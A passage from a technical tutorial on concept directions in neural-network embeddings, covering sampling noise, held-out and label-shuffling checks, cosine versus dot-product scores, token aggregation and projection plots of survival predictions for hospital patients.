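Two perpendicular directions can both rank a concept well. If a concept raises two independent coordinates by 2 each, and each has a variance of 1, then ranking by either coordinate alone gives an AUC of 0.92. A high AUC therefore shows that a direction ranks the concept well, but many other directions may do so too.

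Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors disagree because the datasets contain different mixtures of pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but 0.5% of ADE20k's. Noise may also contribute, because the researchers estimated the vectors from 60% of each dataset, which would include roughly 730 dog pictures from Pascal but only about 60 from ADE20k. Comparing vectors from two halves of the same dataset would show how much they disagree when the mixture is the same.

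Other kinds of explanation also changed with the dataset. The researchers labelled 123 neurons with the concept that each responded to most, and 60 of them received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. When the researchers explained the network's "corn field" predictions as a weighted sum of concepts, "dog" was among the most important concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

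They recommend choosing examples that resemble the network's training data. For a projection plot, the examples should also resemble the inputs the analyst wants to rank.

When language models write the examples, the direction may also depend on which model is used. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) generated examples of six concepts with two models, using the same prompts. It compared the two resulting directions with a noise baseline made by splitting one model's examples in half. It recommends that researchers either use one generating model and name it, or average the direction over several.

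### How much of a direction is noise

Even with a fixed source, a new sample of examples gives a new vector. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues derive the size of this variation exactly. If the embeddings in the two groups have covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, the estimate is correct on average and its covariance is

Cov(v) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀.

The sum of the diagonal entries of a covariance matrix, its trace, is the total variance over all coordinates. The expected squared length of the noise is therefore

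tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₀)/n₀.

Every coordinate adds to this total, including those that the concept does not affect.

Suppose an embedding has 512 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1 in both groups. The true means differ by a vector of length 2, and the analyst has 50 examples per side. The expected squared noise is 512/50 + 512/50 ≈ 20.5, compared with a squared length of 4 for the true difference. In so many dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so their squared lengths add, and the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about

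2/√(4 + 20.5) ≈ 0.40.

The estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.40 with the true direction, which is an angle of 66 degrees. Along the true direction, the two groups' average scores are 2 apart and the AUC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92. Along the estimated direction, the gap on new inputs is only 2 × 0.40 ≈ 0.81, and the AUC falls to Φ(0.81/√2) ≈ 0.72. With 5,000 examples per side, the squared noise is only about 0.2, the cosine rises to about 0.975, and the AUC returns to 0.92.

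Noise matters more when the random inputs used for comparison often show the concept. If half of them show it, the expected difference is half as long, but the noise hardly changes. With 50 examples per side, the cosine then drops from 0.40 to about 0.22.

Real embeddings have correlated coordinates with unequal variances, but the trace formula still holds. An analyst can estimate the noise by summing the sample variances of the coordinates in each group, dividing each sum by the number of examples in that group, and adding the results. If this total is N² and the estimated vector has length ‖v‖, the cosine with the true direction is roughly √(1 − N²/‖v‖²). If N² is close to ‖v‖², there is little evidence that the groups differ.

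### How fast the noise shrinks in trained networks

Wenkmann and Garreau's *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* studies the common case where concept examples are scarce and random ones are plentiful. It keeps the concept set fixed and varies the number N of random examples. The total variance of the difference of means is then exactly tr(Σ₀)/N, so doubling N halves it.

They also proved that, for logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, the vector's fluctuations around its limit become normally distributed as N grows, with a variance proportional to 1/N. The proof assumes that the vector converges to this limit, that random embeddings lie on every side of the concept set's mean, and that some technical conditions hold.

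To test this, they raised N from 10 to 300, estimated 50 vectors at each value and added up the variances of the coordinates. They repeated the experiment ten times and fitted curves of the form a/N + b. A pure 1/N decline has b = 0 and reduces the variance by 97% over this range. The fitted curves imply these reductions:

| Estimator | Images | Tabular data | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 95% | 87% | 97% |
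| Logistic regression | 86% | 68% | 74% |
| SVM | 37% | 48% | 54% |

The image column covers striped, zigzagged and dotted textures in one layer of ResNet50. The tabular column covers "male" in one layer of a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The text column covers positive, negative and neutral adjectives in one layer of a classifier of film reviews.

Wenkmann and Garreau report that the variance declines roughly as 1/N for every estimator. Their fits support this well for the difference of means but poorly for the SVM. In the image network, the SVM's curve is 3.01/N + 0.488, so most of the variance at N = 300 comes from the constant. They note that some settings converge slowly, so the variance might still fall at a larger N. Until someone shows that it does, an analyst who uses an SVM cannot count on extra random examples to make the direction more stable.

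Adding random examples also doesn't reduce the noise from the concept set. In the 512-dimension example, 50 concept examples contribute 512/50 ≈ 10.2 to the squared noise. Even with unlimited random examples, the cosine would rise from 0.40 to only 2/√14.2 ≈ 0.53. Repeated estimates would be almost identical because they would use the same 50 concept examples, but each would be 58 degrees from the true direction. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the size of the concept set, larger sets generally gave steadier vectors for images, tables and text. They caution that a large set can still represent the concept badly.

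Using all the examples for one direction is better than dividing them among several, as *α-TCAV* also recommends. In the example, one vector computed from all 5,000 examples per side has a cosine of 0.975, while dividing them among 100 vectors gives cosines of about 0.40.

### Why a noisy direction looks convincing

Plotting the examples used to estimate the direction will not reveal the problem. With 50 examples per side, the two groups are 4.95 apart along the estimated direction and each has a standard deviation of about 1, so the AUC exceeds 0.999. Only 0.81 of that gap comes from the concept, and the other 4.14 arises because the same examples were used to estimate the direction. Each example contributes one fiftieth of its group's mean, including its random deviations in all 512 dimensions, so the direction leans towards the concept examples and away from the comparison examples.

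The two groups still separate when they come from the same distribution and the labels are meaningless. The estimated vector is then pure noise with a length of about √20.5 ≈ 4.5, and the groups are that far apart along it. A plot of these examples shows two clearly separated groups with an AUC of 0.999, but the AUC on new inputs is 0.5.

| Examples per side | Cosine with true direction | AUC, new inputs | AUC, estimation examples | AUC, estimation examples, no true difference |
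|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.72 | >0.999 | 0.999 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Classifiers overfit even more readily, because training pushes them to separate the groups. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can reproduce any two-way labelling of d + 1 points if no single hyperplane contains them all. Setting the score w · φ(x) + b to 1 for every point with one label and −1 for every point with the other gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. These equations always have a solution when the points meet that condition. In a plane, for example, a line can separate three points that are not in a row, however they are labelled. With four points at the corners of a square, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other.

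With 512 coordinates, a linear classifier can separate up to 513 examples, however they are labeled. The flattened image layers that Kim and colleagues used can have tens of thousands of coordinates. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained classifiers on 100 language-model embeddings of 8,192 numbers each, and points out that such a classifier fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is a real signal.

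### Held-out inputs

The most important safeguard is to rank held-out inputs. With few examples, the analyst can cross-validate by splitting them into, say, five parts, estimating the direction from four, scoring the fifth, and repeating until every part has been scored once.

Any choice the analyst makes by looking at the scores, such as the layer or the penalty strength, needs its own data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* chooses the penalty with a second round of cross-validation inside each training portion, so the test examples never influence the choice.

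Small test sets give uncertain results too. When there is no real signal, the standard deviation of the AUC is √((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀)), where n₁ and n₀ now count the test inputs. This is 0.06 for 50 inputs per side and 0.13 for 10. An AUC of 0.72 is therefore strong evidence of a signal with 50 inputs per side, but could be chance with 10.

### Resampling

Testing on held-out inputs measures how well a direction ranks them, but estimating how far the direction would move with different examples requires resampling. The analyst splits each set in half, estimates a direction from each half, and computes the cosine r between the two directions. Because each half is smaller than the full set, r understates how closely directions from two full-size samples would agree. The formula 2r/(1 + r) corrects for this, and the square root of the corrected value approximates the cosine between the full-sample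 direction and the true one. In the 512-dimension example with 50 examples per side, r is about 0.09, the corrected value is 0.16, and the square root is 0.40. A single split gives an imprecise r, so the analyst should average over many splits.

The two halves should not share examples, because directions that contain the same noise look more similar. The bootstrap, a common alternative, has this problem because it draws new samples with replacement from the original examples. Two bootstrap directions in the example have a cosine of about 0.55, but the cosine is about 0.5 even when there is no true difference.

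Reusing one of the two sets has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues typically retrain a CAV 500 times with the same concept images but different random images, then test whether the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This measures only the variation from the random images. If an analyst computes two directions from different meaningless concept sets of 50 examples each, but uses the same 50 comparison inputs for both, the directions have an expected cosine of about 0.5. This may partly explain why *Explaining Explainability* found similar directions for opposed concepts that shared a comparison set.

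### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels shows how well the whole procedure scores when they mean nothing:

1. Assign the existing labels to the examples at random.
2. Repeat the whole analysis, including any choice of layer or penalty, and record the score on held-out inputs.
3. Do this B times and count the number k of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels.
4. Compute the p-value (1 + k)/(1 + B).

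In a sound analysis, classifiers trained on shuffled labels should score around chance on average. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained classifiers on 1,000 embeddings from models that process images and text. With random labels, the average held-out accuracy was 0.48 to 0.49 in the three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53. On the same embeddings, classifiers trained to detect whether an input contained visual information reached at least 0.99.

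Choosing the best layer raises the scores even when the labels are random. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a language model's answers to medical questions were correct. With real labels, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layers averaged 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the style of the questions, and one reached 0.62. A fair test therefore compares the best layer under the real labels with the best layer in each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026) does this by searching over the layers again each time it shuffles the labels.

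A classifier with a respectable score may still fail the label-shuffling check. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied the check to embeddings of brain recordings, with 38,912 numbers per participant. Diagnoses were shuffled between participants, so all of one person's recordings shared a label. A classifier that separated Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670 with the real diagnoses. Over 100 shuffles, the average score was 0.517, with a standard deviation of 0.106. Nine shuffles scored at least as well as the real diagnoses, giving a p-value of 0.099. A classifier that separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people scored 0.860, and no shuffle matched it.

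Passing these checks rules out a chance result, but the examples may still be badly chosen. A direction estimated by comparing striped close-ups with random photographs could pass every check, because the two sets differ, and still rank a close-up of a plain wall above a distant zebra. To find that error, the analyst needs test pictures that include close-ups without stripes and stripes seen from a distance.

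## Turning a direction into a ranking: dot products, cosines and centring

Researchers rank inputs along a direction by one of three common scores. These scores give the same ranking if every embedding has the same length and the average embedding is zero, but embeddings from trained networks often meet neither condition.

### Three scores

For an input x, a direction v and a centre of mass c, the scores are:

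- dot product: φ(x) · v
- raw cosine: φ(x) · v / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖v‖)
- centred cosine: (φ(x) − c) · v / (‖φ(x) − c‖ ‖v‖)

Chen uses the centred cosine, with the same centre of mass that he subtracts when he estimates an anchor direction.

Suppose the direction is (0, 1) and the centre of mass is (10, 0). Three inputs then have these scores:

| Input | Embedding | Embedding minus centre | Dot product | Raw cosine | Centred cosine |
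|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (10, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Q | (14, 3) | (4, 3) | 3 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| R | (4, 2) | (−6, 2) | 2 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Each score ranks a different input first. The dot product ranks Q first because it depends only on the second coordinate, which is largest for Q. The raw cosine ranks R first because R's first coordinate is small, even though that coordinate has nothing to do with the concept. The centred cosine ranks P first because P differs from the average input only along the concept direction.

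A linear classifier's score, w · φ(x) + b, ranks inputs in the same order as the dot product with w, since b is the same for every input. The classifier's AUC is therefore also the AUC of the dot-product ranking. Cosines can rank the inputs differently, so an analyst who plots them instead has to measure the AUC again.

### What centring changes

The embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) lie on opposite sides of their centre, (10, 0). Their raw cosines with the direction (0, 1) are only about 0.10 and −0.10, because the first coordinate, which they share, accounts for almost all of their length. Subtracting the centre gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosines with the same direction are 1 and −1.

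A shared component can also make raw cosines misleadingly large. Both inputs have a raw cosine of 0.995 with the direction (1, 0), but this is not strong evidence of the concept that direction stands for, because the average input scores just as high. After centring, both cosines are 0.

Trained networks often produce embeddings with a large shared component. Many layers end with a ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no two of their embeddings can be more than 90 degrees apart. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares the average cosines between transformer embeddings, for several kinds of data, with those of evenly spread random vectors, and finds the transformers' values far higher than chance would produce. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, derive an approximation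 for the average cosine between two inputs:

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + total variance).

With a centre at (10, 0) and a variance of 1 in each coordinate, this gives 100/102, or 0.98, for two inputs picked at random.

Centring moves the zero point of the dot-product scores but does not change the ranking, because (φ(x) − c) · v = φ(x) · v − c · v, and c · v is the same for every input.

For the cosine, the choice of reference sample can change both the sign of a score and the order of the inputs. Suppose two patients have the embeddings (2, 1) and (4, 4), and the direction is (1, 0). If the reference sample's average embedding is (0, 0), the patients score 0.89 and 0.71. If the sample comes from a specialist ward whose average is (3, 0), they score −0.71 and 0.24, and the second patient ranks higher. A plot of centred cosines therefore needs a note saying which inputs the analyst averaged to get the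 centre.

### What the centred cosine discards

The centred cosine does not depend on how far an input lies from the average embedding. Suppose two inputs are at (0.1, 0.1) and (3, 3) after centring. Both have a cosine of 0.71 with the direction (1, 0), but their dot products with it are 0.1 and 3.

Inputs near the centre also have unstable scores. If both inputs shift by −0.2 in the first coordinate, the first moves to (−0.1, 0.1) and its score drops from 0.71 to −0.71. The second moves to (2.8, 3) and its score drops only to 0.68. A slightly different crop of an image, or a new estimate of the centre, could cause a shift like this.

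How much the dot product and centred cosine rankings differ depends on the number of dimensions. If embeddings follow a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, the standard deviation of their distance from the centre is about 32% of the average distance in 5 dimensions, 23% in 10 and 3% in 512. In a large layer whose embeddings are evenly spread, almost no input lies near the centre, and the two rankings are nearly the same. They can differ much more in a network like Chen's, with 5 to 10 dimensions, or in a larger network whose embeddings vary along only a few axes.

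### Scores that pile up at −1 and 1

Chen proves what happens in the extreme case where all the variation lies on one axis. Every embedding then has the form (z, 0, …, 0). If the average of z is z̄, the centred cosine along that axis is

(z − z̄) / |z − z̄|,

which is 1 for inputs above the average and −1 for inputs below it. For example, if four inputs have z = 1, 2, 9 and 12, the average is 6 and the scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The centred dot products, −5, −4, 3 and 6, preserve the order.

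Scores can also pile up when the variation is spread over two axes. For centred embeddings spread evenly in d dimensions, the density of the cosine s with a fixed direction is proportional to

(1 − s²)^((d − 3)/2),

a standard result derived in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). In two dimensions the exponent is −1/2, so the density is highest at the ends, and 20% of scores lie beyond −0.95 or 0.95. That share is 5% in three dimensions and 0.4% in five.

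Chen shows the effect in practice with two versions of a survival network trained on SUPPORT, a dataset of 8,873 severely ill hospital patients. One version's encoder scales every embedding to length 1, while the other's ends with a ReLU and does not constrain length. Chen measured accuracy with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order of survival, which is 0.5 by chance. The index was 0.617 with the constraint and 0.615 without it, so the constraint did not reduce accuracy.

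Without the constraint, many patients' scores clustered near −1 and 1, with few in between. A plot of these scores can show that patients at one end tend to be older than those at the other, but not whether age rises steadily between them. The scores may cluster this way because the network's last layer converts the embedding into a single risk number, so training does little to spread patients along more than one axis.

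With both versions, Chen's main findings were that older patients with cancer tended to have short predicted survival and younger patients without cancer tended to have long predicted survival. He used five clusters for the constrained network and three for the unconstrained one, but he also changed the clustering algorithm. When he applied the second algorithm to the constrained embeddings, the p-values stayed low only up to three clusters. The smaller number of clusters may therefore be due to the algorithm rather than the missing constraint.

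Embeddings that start with length 1 do not keep it after centring. Take the unit-length embeddings (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (1, 0). Their mean is about (0.87, 0), and their distances from it are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.13. In general, for unit-length embeddings,

‖φ(x) − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2φ(x) · c,

so inputs that point the same way as the centre lie closest to it and have the least stable scores.

Chen warns that the constraint may not be enough if nearly all embeddings point in almost the same direction. He suggests adding a training penalty that spreads them over many directions. Spreading them also brings the centre closer to the origin, so centring changes the lengths less. Both remedies require control over training, so for an already trained network, plotting dot products is the simpler way to keep the information about length.

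### How large a score arises by chance

A direction can rank inputs well even when their cosines with it are small. In the earlier example with 512 coordinates, the group means are 2 apart and each coordinate has a variance of 1. If half the inputs show the concept, an average input with the concept lies 1 unit from the centre along the true direction, but its total distance from the centre is about 22.6. Its centred cosine is therefore about 0.044, and that of an average input without the concept is about −0.044. The direction still ranks inputs with an AUC of 0.92, because the cosines within each group also have a standard deviation of about 0.044.

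A random direction gives a baseline for judging a cosine. If a direction is drawn uniformly at random, its cosine with any fixed embedding has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The standard deviation is 0.45 in 5 dimensions, 0.32 in 10 and 0.044 in 512. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* treats cosines more than three standard deviations from zero as significant, which would mean a threshold of 0.13 in 512 dimensions. This rule cannot work in 5 dimensions, because the threshold would be 1.34 and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

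A direction estimated from meaningless labels can produce a wider spread than this, because it is an average of real embeddings and so leans towards the axes along which they vary most. Smith and colleagues give the variance of the cosine between two vectors drawn independently from the same centred data as approximately

Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the data's principal axes (perpendicular axes chosen so that the data are uncorrelated between them). If all the variances are equal, the result is 1/d. If ten of 512 axes share half the variance equally and the others share the rest, the standard deviation is about 0.16, as it would be for evenly spread data in 39 dimensions. Against the baseline of 0.044, scores along a meaningless direction would then look almost four times too spread out.

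*SteerCheck* (2026), which examines directions used to change a model's output, compares an estimated direction with three kinds of random direction:

- directions picked evenly from the whole space
- directions picked from within the eight principal axes with the most variance
- directions made from the original pairs of examples, by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging.

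Sign-flipping keeps the same examples and estimator but removes the consistent effect of the labels. *SteerCheck* named it in advance as the strictest of the three comparisons. The resulting directions are still somewhat related to the original because they reuse the same differences. With n pairs, the cosine between a sign-flipped direction and the original has a standard deviation of at least about 1/√n, or 0.14 for 50 pairs, regardless of the number of dimensions.

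The spread of scores shows how much the embeddings vary along a direction, whether or not the concept causes that variation. To test whether the direction tracks the concept, an analyst can rank labelled held-out inputs along it and along many random directions, then compare the AUCs.

Analysts can also remove dominant axes before computing cosines. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested this on text encoders. In nine encoders where a few directions dominated, removing the top ten greatly reduced the advantage that other similarity measures had over cosine, while removing ten random directions did little. In encoders where the other measures already had almost no advantage, removing the top ten made cosine slightly worse, because those directions carried useful information. Analysts who remove dominant axes therefore risk removing the concept they want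 to rank by.

### Standardised scores

A cosine divides each input's dot product by that input's own length. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, divide by the same number for every input instead. Their score for a concept is

(z(x) · v − m) / σ,

where z(x) is the embedding of x, v is a concept direction of length 1, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training inputs' dot products with v. A score of 2 means that an input lies two standard deviations above the training average.

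Standardising the dot products along one direction doesn't change their ranking, so it keeps the information about length that a cosine discards. It helps when an analyst combines several directions. Suppose dot products with "red" have a standard deviation of 10 and those with "round" have a standard deviation of 0.5. A picture that lies 5 above average on "red" and 1 above average on "round" has standardised scores of 0.5 and 2, so it is only slightly redder than usual but much rounder. If the analyst added the unstandardised differences instead, "red" would contribute five times as much as "round" to this picture's total.

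Zhou and Gerych used sums of standardised scores to search for pictures by their attributes. They added a small network to an encoder trained on images and captions to adjust its embeddings. They estimated directions for 256 concepts together, using a regression that accounts for concepts that often occur in the same picture. They also trained the added network to make these directions closer to perpendicular. In each test, they looked for one picture among 278 by summing scores for ten attributes. Each picture showed a kind of object absent from the training data. The right picture ranked in the top five 72.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% when they trained the added network only to match images with captions and used directions based on group means.

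The group means were better than ConceptBasis for ranking by one concept, with an average AUC of 0.907 over 174 concepts, compared with 0.868. Zhou and Gerych expected this, because a direction based on group means can use anything that tends to accompany the concept. For example, a direction for "aeroplane" can rank pictures partly by how much sky they contain. A multimodal language model assigned the labels used to calculate the AUCs, and Zhou and Gerych caution that these labels may contain errors.

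### From tokens and patches to one score

A transformer computes a separate embedding for each token of a text or each patch of an image. To rank whole inputs, the analyst has to combine the token scores into one number or choose a single token to represent the input.

The method of combining patch scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose an image has 100 patches, and a small dog covers four of them. Those four score 6 each on "dog" and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.24 and the maximum is 6. In a second image, without a dog, every patch scores 0.5. The second image ranks higher than the first by the average but lower by the maximum.

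Averaging the token embeddings and then taking the dot product with the direction gives the same result as averaging the tokens' dot products. This is not true for cosines. For two tokens with embeddings (10, 0) and (0, 1) and the direction (0, 1), the cosines are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The average embedding is (5, 0.5), which has a cosine of only 0.10 because the first token's embedding is longer and so has more effect on the average.

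*The SuperActivator Mechanism* compares five ways to turn the tokens' dot products into one score. The table gives results for classifier-based directions in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which processes text and images. The summary token is an extra token whose embedding represents the whole input. The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. A perfect score is 1.

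| Dataset | Maximum | Average | Summary token | Last token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

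The maximum was best on all six datasets. It also beat asking the model directly whether the concept was present. The researchers used separate validation data to choose the layer and detection threshold for each method and concept.

Taking the maximum works well because only a few of a concept's tokens score clearly higher than other tokens. On OpenSurfaces, even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. Yet most images with the concept contained at least one such token. For most concepts, detection was best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens exceeded. Lower thresholds captured more of the concept's tokens but also too many others.

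The researchers call these high-scoring tokens SuperActivators and trace them to attention, the step in which tokens take in information from one another. Attention is carried out by units called heads, and the researchers analysed an idealised head that both reads and writes along the concept direction. Such a head adds a weighted average of all the tokens' scores to each token's score. The higher a token's own score, the more weight the head gives to other high scores, so gaps between tokens grow from layer to layer. Under a condition on how skewed the scores are, gaps among the highest scores grow fastest. In the trained models, disabling heads of this kind shrank the gap between the top tokens and the rest more than disabling randomly chosen heads did.

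F1 measures yes-or-no decisions at one threshold, so it is only indirect evidence that the maximum ranks inputs well. The maximum also tends to favour long inputs. If the scores of irrelevant tokens are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 averages about 2.5 and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. An analyst who ranks texts of very different lengths by their maximum should check whether the top-ranked texts are mostly long ones.

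The last token does poorly in the table, but it can work when the analyst controls the wording. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) estimated directions from pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The concept was always the final word, so they used the last token's embedding. For images, where the concept could appear anywhere, they averaged over all tokens.

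### Sorting pictures

Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs by sorting pictures from one class at a time by their raw cosine with the CAV, leaving out any pictures used to train it. They ranked striped pictures by a CAV for "CEO" and necktie pictures by a CAV for "model women". The top three necktie pictures all showed women wearing neckties. They suggest that sorting could also reveal biases in the example pictures.

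Sorting pictures within one class makes differences easier to see, because the main subject stays the same. But some pictures will rank first along any direction, even a random one, and a viewer who already knows the concept can easily find a connection between it and those pictures. Three pictures are too few to rule this out. A stronger check would show people the top pictures from the CAV and from several random directions, without labels, and ask which group best fits the concept.

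### Ranking training data

Researchers also rank training examples, to find those likely to give a language model an unwanted trait. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested two ways of ranking training data with them. Each training example consists of a prompt x and a response y that the model will learn to imitate. The "vector filter" scores the example by a dot product,

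v · a(x, y),

where a(x, y) is the model's embedding of the prompt and response. The "projection difference", which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed, subtracts the score of the response y′ that the model already gives to the same prompt:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

This is a form of centring with a different centre for each prompt. Unlike subtracting one fixed centre, it can change a ranking by dot product. If one training response scores 5 and the model's own response also scores 5, the difference is 0, and training on the example should do little to strengthen the trait. If another training response scores 3 and the model's own scores 0, the difference is 3. The projection difference therefore ranks the second example above the first, reversing the vector filter's order.

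Kowal and colleagues tested these rankings on four datasets, each a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. They removed the highest-ranked examples, trained the model on the rest, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were, from 0 to 100. They compared the results with those from influence functions, a slower method that uses gradients to estimate how each training example affects the model's output. Both rankings did better than influence functions when the harmful examples resembled the questions used to test the model, as with bad medical advice and extreme opinions. They were less reliable on mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. A wrong step in a calculation can evidently make a model worse even if the text doesn't score high on "evil".

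The rankings are much faster to compute than influence functions. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds and influence functions 1,161 seconds. The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model has to generate its own response to every prompt.

Kowal and colleagues also ranked OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but it also raised the "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked as safest, the model still scored 67 and its "evil" rating was 0.8. Part of this drop in the "evil" rating may come from using less data, since the rating generally rose with the number of training examples. Training on a random 5% of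 the conversations for comparison would show how much the ranking contributed.

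## Projection plots and how to read them

An analyst can plot the inputs' projection values against properties that people already understand, such as a patient's age. Chen designed four plots: a scatter plot of one feature, a heatmap of many features, a heatmap of predicted survival, and a display of randomly chosen inputs. He drew the first three for the SUPPORT patients, along the anchor directions of five clusters. His main example is cluster 1, in the version of the network that gives every embedding a length of 1.

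### Splitting the patients

Chen divides the 8,873 patients into three groups:

| Group | Patients (approx.) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6,211 | Train the network and tune its settings |
| Estimation | 665 | Find the clusters, the centre of mass and the anchor directions |
| Plotting | 1,997 | Compute projection values, draw the plots and run the tests |

The statistical tests he applies to the plots assume that the patients' projection values are independent. The training patients' values are not, because training adjusts the encoder to all of these patients at once, so each one's embedding depends on the others. The plotting patients have no influence on the encoder or the directions, so their values are independent once both are fixed.

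A plot of training patients can look very different from a plot of new ones. Suppose a network has memorised its training patients and places those who died early at one end of a direction. Older patients tend to die sooner, so a plot of the training patients would show a strong link with age. The positions of new patients might still be unrelated to age, but only a plot of new patients would show this.

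The training patients can come from a different population, as long as they are independent of the other two groups. Chen trained a second network on breast cancer patients from Rotterdam, then estimated directions and drew plots with patients from a German study. Those plots show how the network arranges the German patients, and it might arrange the Rotterdam patients differently.

### One feature against the projection value

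In the scatter plot, each point is one patient from the plotting group. The horizontal axis shows the patient's projection value (here a centred cosine), and the vertical axis shows a continuous feature, such as age. For cluster 1's direction, patients with higher projection values tend to be older.

The scatter plot shows every patient, so you can see how much the ages overlap and where there are few patients. But it handles only one feature at a time, and it works poorly for two-valued features because all the points fall on two horizontal lines.

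### The heatmap of features

To show all 14 features together, Chen divides the horizontal axis into seven bins of equal width. The projection values for cluster 1 run from −0.99 to 0.99, so each bin is about 0.28 wide. The leftmost covers −0.99 to −0.71 and the rightmost 0.71 to 0.99. Each row stands for one value of a feature, such as "metastatic" for cancer, or for a range of values, such as a quarter of the ages. The colour of a cell gives

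(number of patients in the bin with that value) / (number of patients in the bin).

In the heatmap for cluster 1, older patients, patients with at least one comorbidity (an additional illness) and patients with metastatic cancer become more common from left to right.

Each cell shows the fraction of patients in a bin who have the feature. This is easy to confuse with the fraction of patients with the feature who fall in that bin. Suppose the rightmost bin holds 100 patients, 60 of whom have metastatic cancer, and a middle bin holds 600, 120 of whom have it. The cells show 0.6 and 0.2, but the middle bin has twice as many patients with metastatic cancer, so most patients with the disease are outside the rightmost bin.

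The colours also don't show how many patients a bin contains. If the true share is 50%, the standard error of the observed share is 2.5 percentage points in a bin of 400 patients and 25 points in a bin of four. When projection values cluster near −1 and 1, as they did without the length constraint, the colours in the middle columns are based on very few patients.

Printing the number of patients above each column makes this problem visible. The analyst can instead use bins that hold equal numbers of patients, here about 285 each. These bins differ in width, so the plot needs to show their boundaries.

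### The heatmap of predicted survival

The survival heatmap uses the same seven bins, but its vertical axis is time. For bin j, which contains nⱼ patients, the cell at time t shows

Sⱼ(t) = (1/nⱼ) Σ S(t | xᵢ),

where S(t | xᵢ) is the network's predicted probability that patient i survives past time t, and the sum runs over the patients in the bin. Reading up a column gives the average predicted survival curve for that bin.

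For cluster 1, the curve in the rightmost bin falls quickly. Chen used the rightmost column of each heatmap to order the five clusters from the shortest predicted survival to the longest:

| Cluster | Patients with high projection values |
|---|---|
| 1 | Older, with metastatic cancer and at least one comorbidity |
| 5 | Older, often with cancer, with low or normal temperatures |
| 2 | Younger, with high temperatures and high sodium levels |
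| 3 | Middle of the age range, without cancer, with low or normal temperatures |
| 4 | Young, without cancer, often without comorbidities |

These are predictions, and the network puts about 38% of comparable pairs of patients in the wrong order. An analyst would also have to plot observed survival to see whether patients in the rightmost bin really died sooner.

Averaging also hides differences between patients in the same bin. Suppose half have a constant death rate of 2 per year and the other half a rate of 0.2 per year. Their predicted chances of surviving the first year are 14% and 82%, and the average, 48%, describes neither half.

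The shape of the average curve is also misleading, because it can suggest that each patient's risk declines with time when every patient's risk is constant. The average drops to 34% after two years and 28% after three, losing 52% of its value in the first year, 28% in the second and 20% in the third. It falls more slowly each year because high-risk patients die first and low-risk patients make up a growing share of the survivors. Plotting the 10th and 90th percentiles of the predictions alongside the average would show that the bin contains two very different groups.

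### Random inputs from each bin

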